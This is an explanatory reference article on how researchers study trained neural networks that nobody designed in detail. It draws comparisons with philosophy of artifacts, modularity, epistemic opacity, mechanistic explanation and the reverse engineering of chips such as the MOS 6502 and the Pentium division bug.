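# How to study built artifacts that nobody designed in detail: trained networks compared with organisms, old software and chips

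## What is a built artifact that nobody designed in detail?

A trained neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on many numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are networks of this kind and can have trillions of weights. Companies build them deliberately, but nobody writes down how the finished network turns a question into an answer, so anyone who wants to know has to study the network after it is trained.

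Some older things were also built, to a degree, without a detailed design. Farmers bred crops for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and some businesses still run programs that several generations of programmers have patched. Researchers who study trained networks have borrowed methods from biology, engineering, and the reverse engineering of chips and old software. How well these methods fit depends on what kind of object a trained network is, especially on which of its properties someone intended.

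### Which properties the maker intended

Philosophers usually define an artifact as an object that someone made intentionally, for a purpose. Risto Hilpinen's *Artifact* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1999) defines the maker's role more exactly with the Dependence Condition, which requires that an artifact's existence and some of its properties depend on someone's intention to make a thing of a certain kind. *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology* interprets this dependence as counterfactual, meaning that without the intention, neither the object nor those properties would exist.

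The word "some" matters because an artifact always has many more properties than its maker intended. Hilpinen distinguishes an artifact's intended character, the descriptions its maker had in mind, from its actual character, all the properties it turns out to have. A carpenter intends a chair to have a certain height and strength, but nobody intends the pattern of the grain under the seat. So unintended properties are not unique to neural networks.

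A language model differs from an ordinary tool in which of its properties are unintended. Hilpinen calls a property significant if it affects how well the object serves its purpose, as a hammer's weight does and its color usually does not. A toolmaker intends most of a tool's significant properties, and the unintended ones are mostly details like grain and color. A language model's weights are highly significant, because they determine whether it produces fluent answers or gibberish, but nobody intended any individual weight.

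A trained network still counts as an artifact on Hilpinen's account. Hilpinen requires the maker to accept the finished object as the kind of thing they set out to produce, and developers do this when they test a model and release it. A failed training run yields what Hilpinen would call scrap. Authorship also comes in degrees. Hilpinen borrows a medieval ranking of people who make books, from the scribe, who only copies, through the compiler and the commentator, to the author proper. By that ranking, a network's developers are authors of its overall layout, something like compilers of its training text, and hardly authors of its individual weights.

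### How training sets the weights

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients that people do choose:

- The architecture is a formula, f(x; θ), built from simple operations, that turns an input x into an output once the weights θ have values.
- The data are examples, often pairs of an input and the right output.
- The objective is a number, the loss L(θ), which is large when the network's outputs are far from the right ones.
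- The learning rule, or optimizer, says how to change the weights. Its basic form is θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old)).

The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The rule moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets how far. People also choose how to draw the weights' random starting values.

The smallest possible case is a model with a single weight w, which predicts w × x. The only training example has an input of 2 and a right answer of 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², and the weight starts at 1. The model therefore predicts 2, and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the derivative of the loss, 4 × (2w − 6), which is −16 at w = 1. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The model now predicts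 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step raises the weight to 2.28, and after ten steps it is about 2.99, close to the ideal value, 3.

Nobody set the weight to 3 by hand, but in this toy model anyone can still read it and see that the model triples its input. Adding a second weight, so that the prediction is w₁ × w₂ × x, already makes each weight harder to interpret. Weights of 3 and 1 fit the example perfectly, and so do 1.5 and 2. Which pair training reaches depends on the starting weights.

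Training a language model begins with the same procedure on a vast scale. Developers show the model snippets of text and have it predict the next word. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the model repeats this task trillions of times, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. Later rounds of training use human feedback and teach the model to follow instructions.

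The network applies its weights in small units called neurons. A typical neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, for instance replacing any negative result with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The network computes new activations for every input, using weights that stay fixed once training ends.

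Researchers hope to find features and circuits in all this arithmetic. A feature is a property of the input or of the task that the network represents in its activations. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out one identifiable job. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives an example from early work on image networks in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Researchers found neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars, and the connections between them showed that a car detector drew on wheel detectors active below the body of the car, along with other visual signals. Most neurons in language models, however, respond to many unrelated words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons.

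No engineer put a wheel detector into the network. Much smaller networks can also learn mechanisms that nobody designed. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes how researchers trained a small network on modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, and then worked out what it had learned. The network used Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities to turn addition into rotation about a circle, a method its designers had not anticipated.

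### A scale from specified to selected

Intention comes in degrees, and so does the difference between artifacts and natural things. *Artifact*, the current article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (a later text than Hilpinen's of the same title), reports that the anthropologist Dan Sperber gave up on defining the term because cases fall along a continuum for every part of the definition. The continuum is useful for studying trained networks because it shows what they have in common with more familiar objects.

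| Object | What people specify | What nobody specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | The members, the joints and the grades of steel | The tiny flaws and grain of the metal |
| Processor | The instructions it must carry out and the logic for doing so | The position of most transistors and wires, which layout software picks under the designers' rules |
| Program patched for forty years | Each line, at the time somebody wrote it | The way the lines now work together |
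| Bred crop | Which plants reproduce | The genes behind the wanted trait, and how they shape the plant |
| Electronic circuit found by artificial evolution | The available components, and the score by which candidates compete | The wiring, and the physical effects it relies on |
| Trained network | Architecture, data, objective and learning rule | Every weight, and so the method by which the network does its task |

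These objects do not fit neatly on a single line. Nobody intended the old program as a whole, although somebody intended every piece of it. A crop breeder starts from a plant that already works. Sperber's example is the seedless grape, which seems to have lost its biological function, but whose fruit still attracts eaters who spread the vine, now by cuttings. The developer of a network starts from random numbers instead. The network belongs at the far end only because of its weights, since its architecture is about as fully specified as the bridge.

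"Selected" is also a loose word for what happens in training. Breeders and evolutionary programs produce many variants and keep the best. Gradient descent, the procedure in the worked example, adjusts a single network by calculating which way to move each weight. In both processes only the score counts, so it makes no difference how hard the inner arrangement would be for a person to follow.

### Why designers make modules

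People mostly understand complicated things one piece at a time, and whether they can depends on how those things are put together. Herbert Simon (1962) approached this question in *The Architecture of Complexity* with a story about two watchmakers. Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus builds each watch in one run, and whenever he puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, which makes 111 assemblies.

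Suppose a watchmaker has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus gets through all 1,000 additions with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 times in a million attempts, and loses the work on about 100 parts when he is interrupted. Hora finishes a ten-part subassembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten, and loses about five parts when he is interrupted. Herbert Simon concluded that Tempus needs around 4,000 times as long per watch. (Simon counted five parts for every attempt Hora makes, though most of those attempts run to the full ten. Counting every part handled gives a ratio nearer 2,000.) Complex things that arise from simple ones will therefore tend to have stable intermediate forms, because those without them rarely have time to arise.

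Things built Hora's way tend to be what Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within modules and weakly between them. Simon gave the example of a well-insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out in hours, while differences between rooms last for days. Each room behaves almost independently over the short run, and over the long run only its average temperature affects the others, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. Simon warned that people might be largely unable to understand a complex system without this structure, because following it would take more memory and calculation than they can manage.

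Designers have good reason to want such walls. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that modules in ordinary software let an engineer analyze, change or reuse one component without going through the rest. Training doesn't favor modules for this reason, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs, and a tangled network scores the same as a tidy one that predicts equally well. The watchmaker argument doesn't carry over easily either. It needs parts that are joined one after another and fall apart when the work is interrupted, whereas a network is complete from the first step of training, with all its weights in place and changing together.

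Experiments with simulated evolution support this. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012), modular networks evolved when selection penalized connections, even in an environment that never changed. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), networks that evolved without this penalty did not become hierarchical, even when the task was hierarchical. This evidence suggests that modules come from a penalty on connections, which the basic learning rule does not include.

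Trained networks do show some modularity. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) measured how readily a network's neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. Trained networks were typically more clusterable than random ones, and large image classifiers were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 copies of themselves with the weights shuffled. Lee and colleagues used a test closer to what an engineer would want. They split classifiers into smaller components and checked whether the components together still agreed with the original on borderline inputs, where a slight change flips the answer. Language networks largely passed and vision networks often failed. But each component handles its own set of output categories, so a pass shows that the network can be split by category, which is a much weaker result than finding that separate parts carry out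 separate steps of the computation.

### "Grown, not built"

Researchers often say that neural networks are grown, not built. Amodei credits a milder wording, "grown more than they are built", to Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and a pioneer of research into the insides of networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the stronger version, without "more than". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted". In Quanta Magazine, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compared the developer to someone who has watered and weeded around a tomato plant and still has no idea how the plant works.

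A developer chooses a network's architecture, data and learning rule but not the details of what it learns, much as a gardener chooses the species, soil and trellis but not the details of how the plant grows. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Herbert Simon's distinction between blueprints and recipes fits the situation better than gardening does. A blueprint describes a thing's state, and a recipe describes a process that produces it. Developers of networks have an excellent recipe. They also have the full list of weights, which is a sort of blueprint, but it is as large as the network itself and its parts are unlabeled.

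The saying is misleading about how much researchers can measure and control. They can record the state of every part of a network, rerun its training from the same seed with one part altered, and write out the equation for how it learns. Nobody can do any of this with a tomato plant. Simon and colleagues stress that every weight, activation and gradient can be measured at every step, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity rather than opacity. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view, the study of networks reverses the usual order of science, because physicists look for mathematics to describe what they observe, while network researchers already have the mathematics and must experiment to find out what it means.

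The saying is also vague about what remains unknown. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Sean Trott points out that nobody can say in advance which abilities will appear as a by-product of learning to predict words, or explain in general how the known weights produce a given ability. He imagines a machine of cogs and levers that engineers train to emit particular patterns of exhaust fumes, and that also learns to drive. The engineers know what they trained it to do and can see every cog, but they don't know why that training also taught it to drive, or which cogs steer it.

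### Three ways to study such a thing

In the biological approach, researchers treat the network as an organism they have found. They observe it, name its parts, disturb them and record what changes. In the engineering approach, they start from what the network has to do, and test, constrain or rebuild it until it performs within stated limits, whether or not anyone knows the mechanism. In reverse-engineering, they work back from the finished system to identify its parts, how those parts relate and how the system works, ideally in enough detail for someone to build an equivalent.

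In practice researchers mix them freely. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) say in the first paragraph of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the goal is to "reverse engineer" the model, and in the second they compare their difficulties with those of biologists.

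## What do the makers of such an artifact understand about it?

An old argument in philosophy holds that people know best, or know only, what they have made themselves. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge "maker's knowledge." The argument implies that building a network should teach its developers how it works. If it did, they would have little need to borrow methods from biologists or reverse engineers.

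### The maker's knowledge argument

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that science requires knowledge of actual causes. *Hobbes' Philosophy of Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that he thought makers learn these causes by attending to what they do as they build. Anyone else has to reason backward from effects, and the same effect may have several possible causes. Someone who watches one billiard ball strike another sees one motion and then a second, but can't see the first cause the second, even with a microscope. Hobbes therefore accepted only geometry and civil philosophy as full sciences, because people draw the lines and figures of geometry and, as he wrote in 1656, "we make the commonwealth ourselves". He thought physicists could reach only possible causes, since God had made the natural world.

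Giambattista Vico summed up the idea in 1710 by writing that the true (*verum*) and the made (*factum*) are interchangeable. Daboin's *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition* explains his reasoning. Vico held that God knows the world completely because he contains and arranges all its elements, whereas people see it only from outside. He compared divine truth to a sculpture and human truth to a flat picture of it. He defined science as knowledge of the way "by which a thing comes to be", and ranked the sciences by how freely people create their objects, with geometry and arithmetic at the top, followed by mechanics, physics and ethics. He thought experiments help physicists because they let them make something similar to nature. He also denied that the mind can have a science of itself, since it doesn't make itself.

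Esposito's *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition* traces the idea that makers understand what they make from ancient Greek medicine to a synthetic bacterium. Biologists coded into the bacterium's DNA a saying they took from the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot build, I cannot understand." The saying implies that building is necessary for understanding, which is only half of Vico's principle. The maker's knowledge argument also needs building to be sufficient, so that anyone who can make a thing thereby understands it.

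The philosopher Luciano Floridi defends a modern version in *A Defence of Constructionism*. He argues that people know something when they can build, simulate or model it and can also place what they learn in the right network of relations that account for it. He disagrees with Plato, who argued in the *Cratylus* that a weaver knows a shuttle better than the carpenter who made it, because the weaver can tell whether it has the right form. Floridi doesn't see how the carpenter could make a good shuttle without a solid grasp of its blueprint.

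### Where the argument fails

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. To understand a thing is to know the causes that make it what it is.
2. Whoever makes a thing selects and arranges those causes.
3. People know what they themselves select and arrange.
4. So whoever makes a thing understands it.

Step 2 fails for trained networks because the developers bring the network into existence, but the optimizer arranges its weights. This also answers Floridi's question about the carpenter. Suppose he had a machine that kept reshaping a block of wood, each time in whatever direction made the weaving go slightly better. He could produce an excellent shuttle without a blueprint, provided that he could score the weaving. Network developers are in this position. They know good output when they see it, which is the knowledge Plato attributed to the weaver, but they lack the knowledge Floridi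 expected of the carpenter. Floridi's definition holds up better than Vico's because it requires more than building, and developers meet only the first half of it.

Step 2 was always an idealization. No single person arranged every part of Hobbes's commonwealth, and large engineering projects divide the work among thousands of people. Some of them leave and take their knowledge with them, as the computer scientist Peter Naur argued of programmers. Even so, somebody once had a reason for most of the parts in these cases, while nobody ever had a reason for an individual weight in a trained network.

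Researchers who did not arrange a trained network's causes can still test hypotheses about them by experiment, because with a copy of the network they can read every number inside it and change any of them. Hobbes would have expected them to be worse off, since he thought such people could only guess at the causes from outside.

Developers also keep their training recipe, which explains much of a model's behavior at a coarse level. For example, a model writes Portuguese because its training text contained Portuguese. They can damage one exact copy of a model and compare it with an intact one, whereas a biologist's two mice always differ in some way. Developers can also rerun the training, for instance without one document, to see whether some behavior returns. This takes minutes for a small network, but a full rerun of the largest language models costs far too much to settle a single question.

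Some of these advantages aren't limited to the makers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can copy it and intervene in it as freely as its developers can. But the recipe and the retraining require the data, the training code and enough computers.

### Opacity, and three ways to reduce it

Philosophers of science encountered a similar problem in computer simulations before they encountered it in language models. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the usual definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. A process can therefore be opaque to a user but clear to an engineer, or opaque this year and clear the next. Humphreys also defined a stronger condition, essential opacity, in which the person's nature makes it impossible to know all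 those elements. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees.

The word "relevant" in the definition is hard to apply to a trained network. If the relevant elements are the weights, a developer can look up any one of them, and the only obstacle is their number. But if they are features and circuits, the developer has no file that lists them.

Creel (2020) gives a more detailed analysis in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, whose software keeps only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions it detects each second. Physicists there were considering neural networks for the sorting, and some called the prospect a nightmare because they would no longer be able to check why a collision had been discarded. Creel studies opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access, leaving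 aside trade secrets and users who lack training. She divides its opposite, transparency, into three forms.

Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Creel notes that a machine learning system has at least two, the learning algorithm and the one it produces. Developers know the learning algorithm completely, since they wrote it, but know very little about the learned one. Programs that involve no learning can have this problem too. Climate scientists, for example, join many smaller models together and add local fixes, called kludges, until the whole runs properly. People wrote every line of the resulting program but may still be unable to say what algorithm it carries out.

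Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realizes the algorithm, and Creel requires more for it than the ability to read the code. The code that people write to run a network is fairly short and consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add. Programmers understand how it realizes the architecture, but reading it doesn't help them understand how the weights realize the learned algorithm, just as studying the workings of a player piano doesn't reveal the tune on the roll.

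Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its particular input and hardware. Developers can know this in great detail, because they can record every activation that a question produced and replay the whole calculation. They can also trace small effects of the hardware, such as differences in rounding when processors add the same numbers in a different order. Creel disagrees with some philosophers who treat speed itself as a source of opacity, pointing out that the simplest sum on a modern computer is also too fast to follow, yet anyone can check it afterward.

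So the developers of a network can have an almost complete record of each run and hardly any idea what algorithm the network follows. Creel allows for such cases, since she finds no necessary connection between the three forms of transparency. But it seems odd to say that someone with a trillion recorded numbers understands what happened, and explaining why requires an account of what understanding is.

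### Understanding as an ability

The philosopher Henk de Regt treats understanding as a skill. De Jong and De Haro (2026), in *Technological Understanding*, quote two criteria from his work:

- Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent.
- A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, "without performing exact calculations".

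The kinetic theory of gases illustrates de Regt's test of intelligibility. A physicist who grasps the theory can see at once that heating a sealed can raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. De Regt offers the test as sufficient, not necessary, so a theory that fails it might still be intelligible.

We can treat a network's formula and weights as a theory of its behavior. This theory gives the right output for every input, but it fails De Regt's test badly, because nobody can see what follows from it without doing the whole calculation. Theories in ordinary science, by contrast, are often easy to think with but only approximately right.

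De Jong and De Haro extend the account from theories to technology. They propose that a person technologically understands an aim if they can realize it by using an artifact, and that the artifact is intelligible to them if they can recognize the characteristic consequences of operating it without doing so. People who understand umbrellas can foresee that one will keep them dry in a shower but work less well in a strong wind. A radiologist can anticipate how a change of settings will alter an MRI scan, though the scanner is a black box to most patients.

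On one account of technological understanding, an artifact has a physical structure, a phenomenon that the structure produces, a direct aim that the phenomenon achieves, and a further aim that the direct aim serves. In an MRI scanner, magnets and coils produce a signal and an image. The direct aim is an image that meets a specification, and the further aim is to examine a body without cutting it open. Designers must be able to reason about how changes in the structure would change the phenomenon. By these standards, large quantum computers are not yet technologically understood, because physicists understand the relevant physics but nobody has built a machine that works as intended.

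People can use trained networks to translate, write programs and prove theorems. Experienced users can also foresee many of the consequences of using them, so the networks are partly intelligible to them. De Jong and De Haro's account of design fits less well. They hold that successful design always demonstrates technological understanding, but developers have built successful networks without being able to say how changing a given weight would change the output.

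One reply is that developers design the data and the architecture and can reason about those, for example that more Portuguese text will improve the network's Portuguese. That seems right, but then they understand the process that produces the network rather than the network itself. De Jong and De Haro wrote their account for material artifacts and suggest that it could be adapted to software, so networks are more a test of that extension than a refutation of the account.

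### Levels and mechanisms

To understand the product as well as the process, developers need to decide what a good explanation of it would look like. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining a system that processes information. The top level is the task, meaning what the system computes and why. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, meaning how the system represents information and what steps it takes. The bottom level is the physical implementation.

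A cash register's task is addition. It could represent prices in decimal or binary digits, with a different procedure for each, and run either procedure on gears or transistors. So we can know that the machine adds without knowing how. The task of the small network trained on clock arithmetic was known from the start, and the discovery that the network turns addition into rotation belongs to the middle level. Creel notes that her functional transparency resembles this middle level and her run transparency the bottom one.

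Biologists more often explain things by mechanisms. Creel quotes a definition from Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, in which a mechanism consists of "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Explaining a behavior this way means naming the parts, saying what each part does, and showing how their arrangement produces the behavior.

Anyone can inspect the mechanism in the tank of an ordinary flush toilet by lifting the lid. Pressing the handle raises a rubber flap, and the water rushes into the bowl. As the level drops, a float drops with it and opens an inlet valve. The flap falls shut, the tank refills, and the rising float closes the valve. An open overflow pipe stands a little higher than the normal water level and drains into the bowl.

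Someone could test whether the float stops the refilling, or merely rises while something else stops it, by holding the float down and seeing whether the water keeps running. The philosopher James Woodward made this kind of intervention central to the idea of a cause. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else that matters, would change the second. Craver adds an experiment in the opposite direction, in which one sets off the whole behavior and checks that the supposed part responds. For example, flushing the toilet should make the float move.

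Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this tradition to trained networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They stress that the search for a mechanism normally begins with a careful description of the behavior, and that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single activity, or explain it by the channels that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. No single level is the mechanistic one. They think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and should not assume that exactly one division is correct.

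### Six kinds of understanding

These accounts describe several different achievements that are all called "understanding." The table sorts them into six kinds, with a test for each. The classification is original to this reference.

| Kind | Someone has it if they can ... | Example: the flush tank |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | say what the thing will do in an untried situation, before running it | A flush from a half-full tank will be weak |
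| Control | bring about a chosen change in its behavior and leave the rest alone | Setting the float lower saves water, and the tank still refills |
| Mechanism of one behavior | name the parts, activities and organization behind it, and foresee the effect of altering a part | The rising float shuts the valve, so holding it down keeps the water running |
| Mechanism of the whole | write a description from which a stranger could build an equivalent that also fails in the same ways | A drawing of the flap, float, valve and pipes, with every size that matters |
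| Origin | say how the thing would differ if its making had gone differently | Without a US law of 1992, new American tanks would probably release more than six liters |
| Assurance | state a limit on what it will do under given conditions, with reasons that cover untried cases | An uncracked tank won't flood the floor if the overflow can carry more water than the inlet supplies |

The test of prediction follows De Regt's test for theories and de Jong and De Haro's for artifacts. Running a copy of the network to see what happens doesn't count, because it requires no understanding, though it is useful. Control combines de Jong and De Haro's idea of realizing an aim with Woodward's interventions. The test for the mechanism of the whole is Feynman's saying taken literally, and knowledge of a thing's origin is what Vico meant by science. Assurance resembles what Hobbes admired in geometry, where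 a proof about triangles holds for triangles nobody has drawn, though engineers often settle for a bound on the probability of failure.

Someone can have one kind of understanding without another, even of a very simple system. The earlier model with two weights triples its input whether the weights are 3 and 1 or 1.5 and 2. Someone who knows only that it triples its input can predict its output perfectly and still not know which version they have. They can find out by intervening on the first weight. If they set it to 1, the first version returns its input unchanged and the second doubles it.

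Control doesn't require knowing the mechanism either. A householder can find out by trial and error which screw lowers the water level, much as farmers improved their crops. On Esposito's reading, Vico believed that people could predict and control natural phenomena but would never fully understand them, because they had not made them.

Someone can just as easily understand how an artifact works without knowing how it came to be that way, or the reverse. A plumber could take a toilet tank apart, draw every piece and build a perfect replica without learning that Congress influenced its size. A historian of plumbing law might know exactly why the tank holds what it does and not know what the float is for.

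Assurance is the kind of understanding that people most often assume comes with the others. A plumber may understand the float valve thoroughly and still be unable to promise that its rubber seal will last the year. The promise that the floor will stay dry depends on comparing how fast water can enter the tank with how fast the overflow can drain it, so it holds even if the valve sticks wide open. A drain in the bathroom floor would give similar assurance to an owner who had never lifted the tank's lid. But the assurance holds only under certain conditions, and an owner who doesn't know how tanks fail may overlook the one that matters, such as the overflow being clear.

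All six also come in degrees, and a person can have one of them for some of a thing's behaviors and not for others. Developers who have just finished training a network, and have not yet studied it, know its origin only in outline. They know the procedure that produced every weight, but to learn why the network has a particular habit they would have to examine the data or train again. Their control is blunt, because more training will change the network's behavior, often in ways they didn't choose. They can predict its average performance on text like its training data much better than its answer to an unusual question. Their only assurance about its answers comes from restrictions placed around it, such as denying it access to other machines. They begin with no more knowledge of its mechanism than any outsider who has a copy of the weights.

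## How do engineers recover the workings of a chip?

People who want to know how somebody else's chip works start with less than the developers of a network have. They have a sliver of silicon sealed in plastic, and the company that designed it keeps the drawings. Some of them are looking for infringed patents. Others need to replace a part that nobody makes any more in an airliner or a nuclear reactor, or want to check a foreign chip for hidden backdoors. Torrance and James, in *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* (2009), describe how their firm, Chipworks, did such work for paying customers. ("IC" stands for integrated circuit, the technical name for a chip.)

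### From the package to the wiring list

Engineers begin by removing the chip's package, which is called decapping. Hot acid dissolves a plastic package without harming the silicon. Inside, the chip has a layer of transistors, which act as tiny switches, beneath several layers of metal wires joined by vertical connections called vias. Engineers often cut straight through one copy of the chip to learn what each layer is made of and how thick it is. Then they strip another copy layer by layer, with chemicals, polishing or beams of ions. By 2009 a chip could have 12 layers of metal, and a good laboratory kept more than a hundred recipes for removing them. Stripping destroys the chip, so engineers who make a mistake need another copy.

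The engineers photograph each layer. An ordinary microscope works for older chips, but features much smaller than a quarter of a micrometer require an electron microscope. Each picture covers only a small tile, so software stitches thousands of tiles into an image of the layer. It then aligns the layers so that the vias meet the wires above and below them. Engineers trace every wire and mark every component, using image recognition as much as they can. The result is a netlist, a complete list of the components and what each one connects to.

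A netlist can list individual transistors or gates, which are small groups of transistors that compute simple logical functions. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Designers assemble most digital chips from a library of ready-made gates called standard cells, so once software can recognize a cell, it can find all the copies.

A speck of dust can look like a break in a wire, and one false break makes the recovered circuit wrong. Engineers therefore search the netlist for things that no working design would contain, such as a wire that leads nowhere or two outputs shorted together. On one chip with 12,000 gates, the Chipworks team traced everything twice and compared the results. They also recorded signals from a working copy of the chip and fed them to a simulation of their netlist, which produced the same outputs as the chip.

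Newer chips are much harder to reverse-engineer. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reverse-engineering hardware. Among the papers on opening chips that name a chip generation, most cover generations introduced between 1999 and 2010, and none covers the current one. The reviewers expect people will always have to correct the output of image recognition. They also tested all 30 of the field's published tools and data sets and could reproduce the key results of only seven, so the field's claims of near-perfect accuracy deserve some caution.

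### Where measurement ends

Up to the netlist, a better photograph could settle any question, such as whether two wires touch. Recognizing gates also takes deduction. If engineers treat every signal as either 0 or 1, they can work out a gate's function from its transistors. Interpretation begins when they group the gates into blocks and say what each block is for, because the netlist doesn't mark the borders between blocks or name them. Torrance and James call organizing the circuit diagram one of the steps "requiring the most thought", because a badly arranged diagram of a correct circuit can be almost impossible to understand.

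A few gates in the MOS 6502, a processor from 1975, show the difference. Ken Shirriff, who reverse-engineers old chips and writes about them, traced these gates in *The 6502 microprocessor chip* (2013). They take in three bits when the chip adds two bytes: the top bit of each byte, and the carry that arrives at the top position. They output 1 in exactly two cases:

- Both top bits are 0 and the carry is 1.
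- Both top bits are 1 and the carry is 0.

An engineer can tell from a chip's wiring that a block of gates turns on its output when two bytes with the same top bit add up to a byte with a different top bit. To name the block, the engineer also has to know that programmers often use the top bit to mark negative numbers, so that a byte covers the range from −128 to 127. The output is then an overflow flag, which warns the program that the sum fell outside that range and has the wrong sign. For instance, adding 100 and 100 gives 200, which reads as −56. A program that uses bytes for the numbers from 0 to 255 runs on the same gates but can ignore the flag, because for that program 200 is correct.

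### The MOS 6502

The 6502 and its close variants ran the Apple II, the Commodore 64 and the Nintendo Entertainment System. Many programmers knew its instructions by heart, but according to Visual6502's *F.A.Q*, almost nobody except the original designers understood how the chip carried them out. Visual6502 is a project by three enthusiasts to recover that knowledge. The chip attracted them partly because people had laid it out by hand, without a computer to optimize the routes of the wires (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010, *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*).

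The team photographed the surface of a chip, stripped it down to the silicon, and photographed it again. Greg James assembled about 200 pictures and drew the outline of every feature by hand. This took him six weeks of spare time. He had earlier spent two months trying automatic tracing, but cleaning up its mistakes took longer than drawing. Simple geometric rules were enough to turn the outlines into a netlist, because a transistor forms wherever one kind of silicon line crosses another. The team made only eight errors in more than 20,000 components and caught all of them while drawing.

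*The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* (Cox, 2011) reports that the netlist has 3,510 transistors. The team simulated it together with the Atari 2600's video chip and ran real Atari games on the pair. This is good evidence that the netlist is right, although games don't exercise every part of a processor. The success is also surprising because the simulation leaves out most of the physics. Its transistors switch instantly, and its wires have no resistance. If power and ground briefly connect, the simulation treats the connected wires as ground. The games still run because the 6502's designers had worked hard to make small voltage differences irrelevant.

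At that point the team had a working replica and could begin to explain it. NESdev Wiki's *The reverse engineering process* preserves their list of steps, which puts the study of the chip's logic after the netlist and the simulation. The team recovered the connections from the silicon, but according to NESdev Wiki's *Hanson's Block Diagram*, most of the signal names in their simulator come from a block diagram that Donald Hanson made from the original blueprint in 1982.

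The netlist also let the programmer Michael Steil work out how the 6502 came to have some undocumented features that nobody had planned. The chip reads its instructions as one-byte codes. Of the 256 possible codes, the online reference *MOS 6502* counts 151 as documented and 105 as undocumented. One undocumented code loads the same byte into two registers (small stores for numbers) because it activates the circuitry for two documented instructions at once, a combination the designers did not intend. Neuroscientists later tried their own methods on the simulated chip, where they could check the results against its known workings.

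### The Pentium's missing table entries

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that his Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong. Intel replaced the chips at a cost of $475 million. Shirriff (2024) located the fault in the silicon in *Intel's $475 million error*.

The Pentium divides using a version of long division. At each step it picks one digit of the answer, subtracts that multiple of the divisor, and shifts the remainder. It works in base four and allows digits from −2 to 2, so a later digit can correct one that was slightly too large. Let r be the current remainder divided by the divisor. If the chip picks the digit q, the next step starts from 4 × (r − q). The method works only while r stays between −8/3 and 8/3. If r is 2.5, picking 2 gives 4 × (2.5 − 2) = 2, which is within the range. Picking 0 gives 4 × (2.5 − 0) = 10, which is too large for later digits to correct.

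To pick a digit quickly, the chip looks it up in a table with 2,048 entries, using seven bits of the remainder and four of the divisor. Intel's engineers put 0 in the entries that the chip should never need. But 16 entries along the edge of the region for the digit 2 also contain 0. Eleven of these do no harm, and the chip reaches the other five in about one of every 9 billion random divisions.

The chip stores the table as a grid of transistors. Each row acts as a rule that can fill anything from a few entries to 64, so no single transistor corresponds to a missing entry. Shirriff read the pattern of transistors under a microscope, worked out the rule for each of the 112 rows in use, and computed the table from them. The missing entries fit a specific mathematical mistake. The adder that feeds the table ignores some low-order bits, so a lookup can land one entry too low. The chip's engineers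 had to lower some of the table's boundaries to allow for this, but they mistakenly lowered the top one too.

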